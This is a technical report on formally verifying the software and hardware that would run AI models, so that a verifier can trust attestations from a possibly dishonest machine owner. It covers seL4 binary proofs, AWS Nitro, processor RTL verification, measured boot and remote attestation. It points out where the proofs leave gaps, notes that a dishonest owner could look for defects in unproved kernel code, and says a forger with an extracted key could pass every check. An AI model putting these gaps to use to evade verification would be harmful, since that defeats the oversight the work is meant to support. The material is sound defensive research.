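The example also shows why the source needs its own proof. GCC translated the function faithfully, but the function does not always compute an average. With i = 2³² − 1 and j = 1, the sum overflows to 0, and both versions return 0 instead of 2³¹.

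Loops are harder because the solver cannot examine an unlimited number of iterations. If a loop runs at most a few times, the tool writes out every iteration. Otherwise, it looks for a point in each version of the loop where the variables correspond, and proves by induction that they correspond on every visit. The first plausible correspondence worked for 33 of 43 loops, but one loop took 84 attempts. An untrusted search program finds these proofs and a separate checker validates them, although the two share some code.

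The results depended heavily on how aggressively GCC optimised the code:

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Function pairs | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Of the 26 pairs aborted at level 1, 21 involved functions that operate the hardware, which the 2009 proof also leaves out. Three involved start-up functions with nested loops, and two came from an optional fast path. At level 2, most failures occurred because GCC had restructured a loop so much that the tool found no matching points. Sewell and colleagues found no GCC bug. The fully proved binary runs 15% to 20% slower, depending on the system call.

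They did find places where the parser and GCC interpreted C differently. The parser treated enumerated constants as 32-bit, but GCC on Arm uses the shortest type that fits. They changed seL4's source to avoid the problem, and a developer who wants this kind of proof for other code should expect to make similar changes.

The result replaces GCC, the linker and the C parser in the trusted computing base with the SMT solvers and the conversion tools. It applies to the binary as a file, so Sewell and colleagues had to assume that the loader places the code and data correctly in memory. An attestation may measure memory after loading, in which case a verifier who wants to apply the theorem to the measured program also has to show that the memory contents correspond to the file.

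### What the proof covers today

Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. Moving from 32 bits was hard because the number of states a solver must consider grows exponentially with register width. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* currently lists binary correctness for only one platform, a development board with a 32-bit Armv7 processor. The tool had fallen behind changes in seL4 and GCC, and in September 2025 Spinale was rewriting it. The checker was finished but the search program was not, and 64-bit Arm and optimisation level 2 were still goals. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes the work as continuing a year later.

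Servers mostly use x86-64 or 64-bit Arm, and for both, the seL4 proofs cover the C code but not the compiled binary. The 64-bit Arm proofs now include correctness, integrity and confidentiality, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, while the list of verified configurations gives only functional correctness for x86-64.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains outside the proofs even on the best-covered platform:

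- about 340 lines of assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and operating the hardware
- about 1,200 lines of boot code
- the management of caches and of the TLB, which stores recent address translations
- devices that access memory directly, which the proofs assume to be absent or well behaved
- timing channels, through which a program could learn secrets from how long something takes

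The assumption about devices matters greatly for AI because GPUs read and write memory directly. None of the verified configurations covers the hardware unit that restricts this access. The proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single core, and developers have found defects in the multicore version.

The seL4 Foundation reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defect in verified code, but small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixes a possible crash in cache maintenance on Armv7, the architecture with the binary proof. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, in which Anthropic reported a number of the problems. This record is strong evidence that the proofs work. A dishonest owner could also use it to decide where to look for defects, because the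 unproved code runs with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel.

### A proof in commercial use that stops at the source

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses formal proof on a much larger commercial scale. Its Nitro Isolation Engine separates customers' virtual machines from each other and from the rest of the hypervisor. Since June 2026 it has been generally available on all AWS machines with Graviton5 processors, which are 64-bit Arm chips. Engineers moved the isolation code into a small, separate component that they designed for verification from the start. They wrote it in a restricted subset of Rust and defined that subset's meaning in Isabelle/HOL (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

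The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 in 2026. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) list three main classes of proved property:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires, always finishes, and never causes a memory or runtime error.
- **Confidentiality.** An observer who watches the system's actions learns nothing about a virtual machine's state beyond what the specification permits.
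- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

The proofs cover the calls that create, run and shut down virtual machines, and some fault handling. They do not yet cover the management of attached devices or virtual interrupts.

Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The proofs therefore establish ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧ but not ⟦B⟧ ⊆ ⟦C⟧. A verifier with the source could compile it and compare the resulting binary's hash with an attested one. A match would show that the attested binary came from that source, but the verifier would still have to trust that the compiler translated it correctly. Most outsiders currently cannot make this comparison, though AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source and proofs.

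Cloud customers may find this sufficient, since a compiler bug is unlikely to break isolation by accident. A rival state would have more reason to object, because the company being checked also chooses and builds the compiler.

### The size of an AI software stack

seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, by the count of Heiser (2026). The software that serves a language model is far larger. It usually includes Linux, a driver for the accelerators, a runtime library that allocates their memory and starts work on them, a collection of numerical routines (also called kernels), and a scheduler that combines requests from many users. The source of Linux alone exceeds 30 million lines, although any one server compiles only part of it.

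In 2013, seL4 had over 200,000 lines of proof for about 9,500 lines of C, or roughly 21 lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio, even if a developer managed to cut the whole stack down to a million lines, it would need about 21 million lines of proof. The ratio is a rough guide, since it depends on the code and on what is being proved. It also rises as developers add properties and platforms. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) puts the seL4 proofs at more than a million lines.

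The AI code is also harder to verify. Matrix multiplication is normally written as nested loops and relies on floating-point numbers. The 2013 tool could not handle nested loops, and its graph language has only integer arithmetic. The scheduler and driver run on many cores at once. Inference software also changes constantly, and each time a proved function changes, its proof must be checked and often repaired. Even for seL4, the developers say that verification takes longer than writing the software.

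It would take less work to prove only a small layer that isolates the rest of the software, as AWS did. According to the seL4 Foundation, Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is adapting seL4 to run inside protected virtual machines on AMD servers and adding support for remote attestation. Such a layer, once proved, could support the execution link by showing that no other software altered the AI program during its run. It would not establish the behaviour link, because the AI program would remain unproved.

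### Proofs written by AI

By late 2026, language models were writing very large machine-checked proofs, which could make these cost estimates obsolete. It does not matter who wrote a proof if a trusted program checks it. A regulator could even accept a proof from the company under investigation, provided the regulator understood the theorem and ran the checker itself.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 try to prove the 318 results in reglang, a library of theorems about formal languages. It proved all of them, while earlier systems based on language models had proved barely one in eight. The agent also proved 72 lemmas from Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, that nobody had yet ported to the Lean prover. Both are libraries that proofs about software can use, rather than operating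 systems or drivers.

Results for systems software have been more mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested language models on a representative theorem from seL4. Their proofs failed, even after several rounds of revision using the prover's error messages. In the paper's own system, a specially trained model suggests one proof step at a time, and fixed rules repair the errors. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that an AI guided by a user successfully wrote a single large proof about a verified compiler.

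*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (October 2026) automates more of the process. Its pipeline writes Rust solutions to programming-contest problems, translates them into Lean, generates specifications, and proves or refutes each one. It produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications. But contest programs are short and self-contained, and the proofs cover the Lean translation of the source rather than the binary.

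These results suggest that writing proofs may soon no longer take the most effort. Deciding what to prove would still take human work. An AI could easily prove that the averaging function computes (i + j) / 2 with overflow, but this true theorem would be of little use. For a driver or a scheduler, somebody has to specify correct behaviour, and the verifier has to read the specification closely, because a dishonest company could propose one loose enough to allow what the verifier wants to exclude. AI-written proofs also need a semantics to start from, and the processor models described above do not cover accelerators.

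### Why a proved binary leaves the model's conduct open

Suppose that somebody nevertheless proves the whole inference program correct. Let F(W, x) be the output that the network's arithmetic defines for weights W and input x, where x includes the random numbers used to pick words. The theorem would be:

for every W and every x, B applied to W and x yields F(W, x).

The theorem holds for every W, so developers would not have to prove it again for each new model. For the same reason, they cannot use it to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. B correctly runs both a model that outputs a refusal when asked to help design a weapon and one that outputs detailed instructions.

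A theorem about the model's conduct would have to concern F for one particular W, which consists of billions of learned numbers. It would also need a mathematical definition of acceptable answers to every possible request. Regulators rely instead on evaluations, which sample the model's answers. A proof about B can make those evaluations more useful. If the test machine and the deployed machine both run the proved B with the same W, they compute the same function, so the test results also apply to the deployed system.

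## Proving that a processor design obeys the semantics

A theorem about a binary under the ISA semantics applies to a real machine only if the machine obeys that semantics. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (October 2026) verified the compiled kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, against the Sail model of RISC-V. AI agents wrote most of the proof, which took 102 days and came to 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 21 for seL4 in 2013. Unlike the seL4 proofs, it covers the boot code, several cores and devices that access memory directly. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich list the Sail model in their trusted computing base, and they found a bug in it during the work. Their proof goes as far as one can without examining the hardware, so someone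 still has to prove that a processor's RTL obeys the model.

### Comparing a circuit with the semantics

RTL describes a circuit as a collection of storage bits, plus logic that computes their next values at each tick of a clock. Let s be the values of all the storage bits. They include the program counter and registers, which the ISA defines, but also half-finished instructions and pending memory requests, which it does not. An *abstraction function*, abs, turns s into a machine state of the ISA semantics. If Spec is the step function of that semantics, the designers have to prove that

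Spec(abs(s)) = abs(s′),

where s and s′ are the circuit's states when one instruction retires (finishes, so that its effects are permanent) and when the next one does. If the equation always holds, and the circuit and the semantics start in matching states, they match after any number of instructions. Ploix sets out this argument in *Design and Large Scale Formal Verification of Modern Embedded Microprocessors*. A model checker proves the equation for a single instruction, and ordinary induction extends it to all of them. Spec also receives the same interrupts and data from memory as the circuit.

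Most processors start an instruction before the previous one has finished. This is called pipelining, and it makes abs hard to define. Suppose a processor has two stages. The first fetches an instruction and computes its result, and the second writes the result to the register file, which holds the registers. The processor runs a program that doubles x1 with `add x1, x1, x1` and then puts twice the new x1 into x2 with `add x2, x1, x1`. At the start, x1 is 3 and x2 is 0.

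| Ticks | Program counter | x1 in register file | x2 in register file | Result waiting | State under the ISA (pc, x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x1000 | 3 | 0 | none | 0x1000, 3, 0 |
| 1 | 0x1004 | 3 | 0 | 6 for x1 | 0x1004, 6, 0 |
| 2 | 0x1008 | 6 | 0 | 12 for x2 | 0x1008, 6, 12 |

If abs copied the stored values, it would return a program counter of 0x1004 and x1 = 3 after one tick. The program never reaches that state under the ISA, because the program counter has moved past an instruction that has not yet taken effect. So abs has to apply the waiting result first, which gives the values in the right-hand column.

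The second addition needs the new x1 while the register file still holds 3, so the circuit has to *forward* the waiting 6 to the first stage. If the designers left out forwarding, the circuit would compute 3 + 3, abs would return x2 = 6 after two ticks, and the equation would fail.

Other cases are harder. If the waiting instruction is a load, its value may not have arrived from memory yet, so abs has no value to fill in. If the waiting instruction raises an exception, the circuit has to discard the instruction behind it, so abs must not count that instruction. Engineers therefore compare the two states only at selected ticks. They must also prove that such ticks keep occurring, because a processor that hangs might never reach another comparison, and so would never fail one.

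A model checker searches for violations automatically. It turns the circuit and the property into a logical formula that has a solution only if the property can fail, then runs a solver on it. *Bounded* model checking covers runs of up to k ticks from reset, so it can find bugs but cannot rule out a failure at tick k + 1. *k-induction* covers runs of any length with two checks: the property holds for the first k ticks, and whenever it has held for k ticks in a row, it holds at the next one. Suppose a circuit with states 0 to 3 starts in 0 and alternates between 0 and 1. State 2 would lead to 3, but no state leads to 2. Engineers want to prove that the circuit never enters 3. With k = 1 the second check fails, because it includes state 2 even though the circuit can't reach it. With k = 2 the check succeeds, because no state can come before 2. If 2 could also lead back to itself, the basic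 method would fail for every k, and the engineers would first have to prove the *invariant* that the circuit never enters 2.

### The CHERIoT-Ibex verification

Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues applied these methods to a whole processor in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. CHERIoT-Ibex is an open-source 32-bit core from Microsoft for embedded devices. It has three pipeline stages and no branch predictor, virtual memory or built-in cache. It adds a version of CHERI's protected pointers to Ibex, an existing RISC-V core. CHERI's protection depends on *monotonicity*, which means that a pointer derived from another can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original.

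The team built a prototype tool that translates the Sail specification into SystemVerilog so that Jasper, a commercial model checker from Cadence, could analyze the specification and the processor together. In an earlier verification of another CHERI core, Gao and Melham translated the specification by hand, which took so much effort that they covered only instructions that execute without failing.

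When an instruction is about to leave the execution stage, the Sail model uses the current abs(s) to compute what the instruction should do. The predicted result moves through the pipeline with the instruction, and Jasper compares it with each register update and memory request the instruction makes. These checks alone could miss an error that changes a register between two instructions, so the team also proved *continuity* properties, which require the model's input at each instruction to match its output from the previous one.

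The final claim is that, from the same starting state, the processor and the Sail model send the same stream of requests to memory forever. These requests are visible from outside the core, and the claim does not mention abs. Ploix and colleagues chose this form because engineers define abs in terms of the processor's internal signals, and a badly chosen abs could hide errors. For example, if abs left out register x7, the equation could hold even though the processor corrupted x7.

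The proofs hold for runs of any length, provided that memory responds to each request within ten ticks. They cover exceptions, interrupts and all instructions except those for multiplication and division. The team attempted no complete proof for these instructions and expects that one would need specialised tools. The proofs also leave out debug mode, memory bus errors and some control registers. An error in the multiplier could therefore change y without violating anything the team proved.

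A verifier who wanted to combine this result with a proof about a binary would face some further gaps:

- Jasper proved the individual properties, but the team combined them into the final claim with a written argument that no computer has checked. The argument assumes that the processor's state after reset matches the model's.
- The team changed the Sail specification in several places, mainly to permit choices that the RISC-V manual allows. The result is about their version, and a proof about a binary may use another.
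- The processor sometimes marks a pointer invalid when the specification would keep it valid. This is harmless for security, but a program that relied on the pointer would stop where the specification has it continue.

The work exposed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the CHERI extension, which was at an early stage when the team began. Four of them broke monotonicity:

- An illegal load could still reach memory, and its late response could change a pointer's address without the check that protects its bounds.
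- An overflow in the bounds check allowed memory accesses outside a pointer's range.
- Removing one permission could leave a pointer with more permissions than before.
- An interrupt at a particular moment after a jump could cause the processor to save a pointer with altered bounds.

Each of these errors would have undermined any proof that relied on CHERI to keep one program out of another's memory. With the same method, the team also found a memory-protection error in the original Ibex, which engineers had already tested extensively and considered ready for production. The method does not detect leaks through timing, and a separate project found one in CHERIoT-Ibex.

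### Checking a binary on the circuit itself

With an ISA between software and hardware, ten programs and five processor designs need fifteen proofs, one for each program and one for each design. *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) leaves out the ISA and checks machine code directly on the RTL. This approach would take fifty proofs for the same programs and designs, but it needs no separate semantics because the circuit defines what each instruction does.

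The main target was the *unsealer*, a routine of about twenty instructions in CHERIoT's operating system. A program can hold a sealed pointer and pass it on, but can't use it. The unsealer makes the pointer usable for a caller with the right key and needs a master key to do so. When the routine ends, no register may still contain the master key or a pointer that exposes the object's private header.

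The routine has 25 possible exits: one path that succeeds, six that fail, and an exception at each of 18 instructions. For each exit, Rosemeyer wrote a property of the form "if these instructions pass through the pipeline in this order, the registers are safe at the end". Jasper proved 24 of them and found a counterexample to the other. If the sealed object was shorter than 16 bytes, a load could raise an exception while a register still held the unsealed pointer, which gave access to the header. SCI Semiconductor, one of the operating system's developers, confirmed the bug. The property holds if we also assume that callers supply a pointer with suitable bounds and permission to load.

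The result holds in fewer circumstances than the processor proof. Rosemeyer assumed that interrupts are off, memory responds in one tick, and every instruction takes its minimum time. Rosemeyer verified only a short fragment, without branches, of the *switcher*, the most privileged part of the operating system, and made further assumptions about memory for that proof.

Running time also limits the method. The failing paths took between 7 and 45 minutes each, and the time grew by about 173 seconds for every additional tick. The successful path took four hours, though it is only 20 ticks long. Even at 173 seconds per tick, a path of a billion ticks, which a one-gigahertz processor runs in a second, would take more than 5,000 years. The method is unsuitable for a program that runs a language model, but it could suit the short code that measures a program before it starts, which every later claim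 about that program depends on.

### One theorem from application to circuit

Rosemeyer calls this, to the best of the thesis's knowledge, the "first project to formally verify binary code directly executing on formally verified hardware". But Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, had proved theorems about binaries on a verified circuit six years earlier. Their processor, Silver, runs code from the CakeML compiler. One of their examples is a program that counts words, and the proof has these steps:

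1. The CakeML source of the program outputs the number of words in its input.
2. The compiler turns the source into particular bytes of Silver machine code that behave the same way, except that they may run out of memory.
3. The code that handles input and output does what the compiler assumes.
4. Silver's Verilog description, which is its RTL, carries out the Silver instruction set.

All the steps are theorems in the HOL prover, which can combine them into one. Under the combined theorem, if memory initially contains these bytes and an input of up to about 5 megabytes, the circuit eventually halts, and if it halts successfully, its output is the correct number of words. The theorem relates the specification directly to the Verilog, and the ISA appears only in the proof. Lööw and colleagues proved a similar theorem about the CakeML compiler itself running on Silver.

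Combining the layers also revealed that the compiler's correctness theorem had contained inconsistent assumptions about pointer alignment. No machine could satisfy them, so the theorem was true but could not be applied to any real computer. Lööw and colleagues noticed this only when they tried to prove that Silver met the assumptions.

The theorem assumes that memory contains the right bytes, which is a form of the identity link. In the laboratory, a script on a separate Arm core loaded the bytes. Lööw and colleagues list that script among the things they trust. If the machine's owner is the adversary, the owner controls the script, so the verifier needs other evidence of what the script loaded.

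Verified stacks existed before Silver. Lööw and colleagues describe the CLI stack of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which ran compiled programs on a verified processor, FM9001, that LSI Logic manufactured. The stack's programming languages were too simple for practical use. The Verisoft project of the 2000s had a much more complex processor, VAMP, which could execute instructions out of order, but an unverified tool produced VAMP's Verilog.

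A group at MIT combined an application, device drivers, a compiler and a processor for a networked light bulb. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* that bugs tend to arise where two layers meet, because their developers make slightly different assumptions, and that proofs against one shared model of the interface expose them. According to *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, the shared model was a RISC-V specification that linked the Bedrock2 compiler to the Kami processor. In a talk at PLDI, a programming languages conference, the developers described first replacing the hardware and software separately and showing that each verified part worked with a mainstream counterpart. The design therefore uses a real instruction set, unlike Silver's, which was designed for CakeML.

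Its successor is a cryptographic server that runs without an operating system. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies the server against a specification of the whole system's inputs and outputs, covering machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. The server is closer than the word counter to something people would deploy, but is still a small program with a fixed purpose.

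These stacks contradict Rosemeyer's claim as worded. They are consistent with the narrower claim that Rosemeyer used a model checker to verify machine code on an industrial core without going through an ISA. The earlier proofs used interactive theorem provers, and mostly covered processors that researchers had built to be verified. They also established more about each program. Lööw and colleagues proved that the output is correct, while Rosemeyer proved that a routine does not leak certain pointers.

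### How far this is from a server chip

The verified processors differ in how complex they are and in how close the proof comes to the manufactured circuit:

| Processor | Design | Where the proof ends |
|---|---|---|
| FM9001 | very simple | a research circuit language, translated for manufacture |
| VAMP | pipelined, out-of-order | a description inside the prover, before Verilog |
| Silver | 32-bit, one instruction at a time | Verilog |
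| CHERIoT-Ibex | 32-bit, three-stage pipeline | SystemVerilog, without multiplication and division |

An embedded core such as CHERIoT-Ibex has tens of thousands of logic gates, while a server processor has tens of billions of transistors. Silver is also slow, taking about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

A server core is also hard to verify because it may have hundreds of unfinished instructions at once, many of them started on a guess about which way a branch will go, and abs has to account for all of them. Ploix and colleagues could record an instruction's starting state in a single tick because their pipeline is short, but they expect that engineers may have to collect it piece by piece for a longer one. When many cores share memory, the ISA permits several results, so Spec returns a set of states and the proof must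 show that the circuit's next state is in the set. The proof must also cover cache coherence, the mechanism that keeps the cores' copies of memory consistent.

Arm's ISA-Formal method is the closest published industrial equivalent to the CHERIoT-Ibex work. Arm's engineers translated the company's own specification into SystemVerilog and compared it with the RTL of processors much more complex than CHERIoT-Ibex. According to Ploix and colleagues, Arm's engineers obtained only bounded proofs and did not cover exceptions or the memory management unit, which translates addresses and enforces access permissions. Bounded proofs help a manufacturer find bugs before production. But an outside verifier needs to know that no bugs remain, especially in the parts Arm left out, because those parts keep the AI program separate from other software.

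Public work from Intel and AMD concentrates on arithmetic. Intel expanded its use of formal methods after a division flaw in its Pentium processor became public in 1994. In 2009 its engineers reported that they had replaced conventional testing with formal verification for the Core i7's execution cluster, the part that carries out the processor's internal operations. In the 1990s AMD used ACL2 to prove floating-point operations correct, including division on its K5 processor. These proofs cover the kind of operation missing from the CHERIoT-Ibex result, but not the rest of the core. AWS's proofs about its isolation software assume that the hardware is correct. None of the four companies has published a proof that a complete server core obeys its ISA.

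A company could have stronger results that it keeps private, but they would be of little use to a rival state. The state would need the RTL to check them, and chip makers treat the RTL of their server processors as a trade secret.

Larger open-source cores still contain many errors, even though anyone can inspect them. *VSpector* (2026) checks RTL against the written RISC-V specifications. It reported 217 possible violations in CVA6, which can run Linux, and XiangShan, a high-performance out-of-order design. About 68% were genuine, and these came from 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them previously unknown. The developers have fixed 19 and confirmed another 11. The tool cannot prove that no bugs remain, but its results show that an unqualified claim that these two cores obey the specifications would have been false.

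AI may reduce the work needed to close this gap. Ploix and colleagues found almost all their invariants by hand, by studying failed proofs, and Rosemeyer says that writing properties by hand is the main bottleneck. The xv6 proof shows that AI agents can do a lot of similarly detailed work on software, but nobody has yet reported a comparable result for the RTL of a server core.

Even a complete proof about RTL would concern only a description of a circuit. *Synthesis* software turns the description into a network of logic gates, *layout* software decides where to place the gates and wires, and a factory then *fabricates* the chip. Lööw and colleagues loaded Silver onto a programmable chip instead of manufacturing it, and had to trust both the synthesis software and that chip. Industry-standard equivalence checkers can compare the gates with the RTL, but they do not produce proofs that HOL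 could combine with the theorem about Silver. Software can also check the layout against the gates, but a verifier has to inspect or test the fabricated chip itself.

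## How an attestation report names the software that ran

Theorems about a binary, such as the one about Silver's word counter, assume that memory initially contains particular bytes. When the party under suspicion owns the machine, the evidence for that assumption has to come from attestation.

### From the first instruction to the signature

A processor starts by running a short program in read-only memory. Nothing runs before this program to measure it, so the verifier has to trust it. The program reads the firmware from storage, hashes it, records the hash, and only then runs the firmware. The firmware does the same for the next component, and so on. Engineers call this *measured boot*.

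The hashes go into a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only *extend* it:

R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings. Only a restart resets R to its initial value. The final value therefore depends on the exact sequence of components that the machine loaded, as Sokolov explains for the trusted platform module (TPM).

Suppose a server loads its firmware, then the runtime (the program that runs the model), then a file of weights. To keep the numbers small, each component has a three-digit hash. Extending the register R means multiplying it by 7, adding the component's hash, and keeping the last three digits. R starts at 0, and the tested versions have the hashes 412, 087 and 655.

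| R after loading | Tested versions | One byte changed in the runtime (hash now 530) | One byte changed in the weights (hash now 208) |
|---|---|---|---|
| firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| runtime | 971 | 414 | 971 |
| weights | 452 | 553 | 005 |

A verifier who expects 452 rejects both altered machines. The result also depends on loading order, so the tested versions would give 860 if the weights were loaded before the runtime. The machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes, which the verifier can use to recompute R and find the component that differs. The log needs no protection, because recomputing R from a false log would not give the signed value.

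Each component has to be measured before it runs. Altered firmware could record false hashes for everything it loads, but the first code has already recorded the firmware's own hash. In the toy version, the altered firmware could still hide the alteration. If R is 005, for example, loading one more component with the hash 417 brings R back to 452. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a component.

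To request a report, the verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before. The machine returns R, the nonce, a field D and the signature

σ = Sign(k, R || nonce || D)

where k is a private key that ordinary software cannot read. The software that asks for the report may put whatever it likes in D. The verifier then makes five checks:

1. A chain of certificates connects the public key for k to a manufacturer that the verifier trusts.
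2. The signature matches R, the nonce and D.
3. The nonce is the one that the verifier has just sent.
4. R equals a *reference value*, the result that approved software would give.
5. D contains what the two parties agreed it should contain.

A forger who had extracted k from a chip could pass all five.

When a server launches a protected virtual machine, privileged firmware or the processor itself measures it. In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), this measurement is a hash that covers both the data loaded into the new virtual machine and the address where each piece goes. This helps a verifier apply a theorem about a binary file, because such theorems assume that the loader has put everything in the right place.

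### Where the reference value comes from

The verifier can conclude from a matching hash only that two files are identical. To learn anything about what the software does, the verifier has to connect the hash to source code that somebody has reviewed. Recompiling that source often produces a different hash, because compilers and packaging tools insert the time, directory names and other details. A *reproducible build* removes these differences. Anyone who runs the same tools on the same source then gets the same bytes, and a reviewer can compute the reference value without asking the company for it. The reviewer still has to trust the compiler, unless someone has proved that the binary refines the source.

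Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests from Apple devices. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a public log, and devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match the log. This makes it hard to secretly run a special version for one customer. Publication alone does not show that anyone has examined a build closely.

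Weights have no equivalent of a reproducible build. Training a large model again would take months, cost a great deal, and usually produce slightly different weights. The reference value for W therefore has to come from someone who had the weights file. An auditor can hash the weights during a safety evaluation and later look for the same hash in reports from deployed machines. A match links the deployed model to the tested one, but it doesn't show how the company trained it.

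### Proving the code that measures

If the measuring code is wrong, no later hash is reliable. This code is also small enough to prove correct, so an ISA semantics is more useful here than for the AI software itself. Researchers have published proofs for attestation code on microcontrollers and for *security monitors*, which isolate virtual machines on larger processors.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, proved two theorems about VRASED, the microcontroller design described in the first section. The *soundness* theorem concerns a run of the measuring code that starts at its first instruction, with contents M in the attested memory and a challenge c from the verifier. If no reset interrupts the run, the code finishes and leaves this value in a fixed place:

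HMAC(KDF(K, c), M)

HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. KDF derives a one-time key from the challenge and the device's secret key K. M is the content of memory when the code started, so malware cannot avoid detection by moving to another part of memory during the measurement. Under the *security* theorem, an attacker who controls all other software on the device has only a negligible chance of producing a valid answer for contents that the memory did not hold.

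Instead of a complete ISA semantics, the proof uses five axioms about the processor:

- The program counter always holds the address of the current instruction.
- Whenever the processor reads or writes memory, particular wires carry the address and show which of the two it is doing.
- The same holds for devices that access memory directly.
- A reset sets all registers to zero before software resumes.
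- Every interrupt raises a signal.

Two more axioms concern the compiler. A function must leave none of its data in registers when it returns, and the compiled HMAC must behave like its verified C source. The open-source processor core satisfies the first five axioms, according to the team, which did not verify the core. The methods in the previous two sections could replace several of these assumptions with proofs. The last axiom, for example, is a refinement statement about a few kilobytes of code.

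The formal work also exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART, which assumed that an instruction to disable interrupts takes effect immediately. The instruction takes effect after a delay, during which malware could have obtained the secret key.

In VRASED, the verifier must also know K, so it could produce a valid answer itself. A regulator could trust such an answer but couldn't use it to convince a court or another government. A signature avoids this problem because the verifier needs only the public key to check it.

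Even a perfect measurement does not show that the measured code ran. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues addressed this in the proof-of-execution design that their 2019 preprint calls VAPE. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) and other later papers call it APEX. It adds a one-bit flag, EXEC, which software can read but not write. The hardware sets EXEC to 1 when the program counter reaches the first instruction of a chosen region of code. It sets EXEC back to 0 if any of the following happens:

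- The program leaves the region anywhere except at its last instruction, or enters it anywhere except at its first.
- An interrupt or a reset occurs during the run.
- A device accesses memory directly during the run.
- Anything changes the code or the challenge before the measurement ends, or anything except the code itself changes the stored output.

VRASED then computes its keyed hash over the code, the output, the challenge and EXEC. The theorem again assumes that the attacker controls all the software on the device. It shows that the attacker still has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept unless the requested code ran from beginning to end, after the request and before the reply, and produced the claimed output. APEX uses the same five axioms about the processor as VRASED.

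The team used this design to build a fire sensor that can prove that a reported temperature came from code that read the sensor's port. Producing a proof takes at most about 0.9 seconds on an 8 MHz chip. APEX does not check the program for bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that, by default, the design does not protect against an attacker who exploits a bug to send the program down an unintended path.

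The hardware rules would not work on a large AI server. Its operating system interrupts programs constantly, and its GPUs access memory directly throughout the run, so EXEC would always be 0. But the definition of a proof of execution does not depend on these rules, so a server design could try to meet it in another way.

Larger processors usually rely on a security monitor that runs with more privileges than the operating system. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), which surveys such systems for RISC-V, credits one of them, ACE, with "strong correctness and isolation guarantees". But ACE's developers, Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, report in *ACE* (2025) that they have proved only memory safety for a core part of the monitor, and that the proofs of the rest and of its security properties are still in progress.

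The proved part includes *page tokens*, each of which represents one page of protected memory. The theorem is that a token exclusively owns its page, and that a caller who uses the token through its safe functions cannot cause a memory error, whatever arguments it passes. This matters because the monitor's isolation depends on never giving the same page to two virtual machines. The proof covers a model of the Rust source. The monitor also has about 90 lines of assembly that save or change registers, and reasoning about them would require a RISC-V semantics. Ozga and colleagues also assume that the hardware is correct and that switching between virtual machines clears all traces from the microarchitecture.

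ACE measures a virtual machine's code and data, its description of the hardware, and the initial state of its processor. It creates the protected machine in a single call, so an attacker can't tamper with a half-built one. It can also attest without a network. The owner supplies an encrypted file of expected measurements and secrets, and only the intended monitor can open it. The virtual machine gets the secrets only if its measurements match. An AI developer could protect the key to encrypted weights this way, so that only an approved runtime could load them. The test board had no hardware root of trust, so the team wrote the attestation key into the software. The tests therefore show that ACE works and how much overhead it adds, but provide no evidence that it would stop a dishonest owner.

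Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, proved much more, about an early prototype of the CCA firmware. They defined an ideal machine in which each protected virtual machine has its own memory and registers, which nothing else can reach. Six stated rules describe the exceptions, such as registers that carry a request to the hypervisor. They proved that the prototype behaves like this ideal machine. Other software therefore cannot see a protected machine's changes to its private data, and the protected machine never sees a change there that it did not make. A reader has to trust only about 200 lines of definitions to know what the theorem means.

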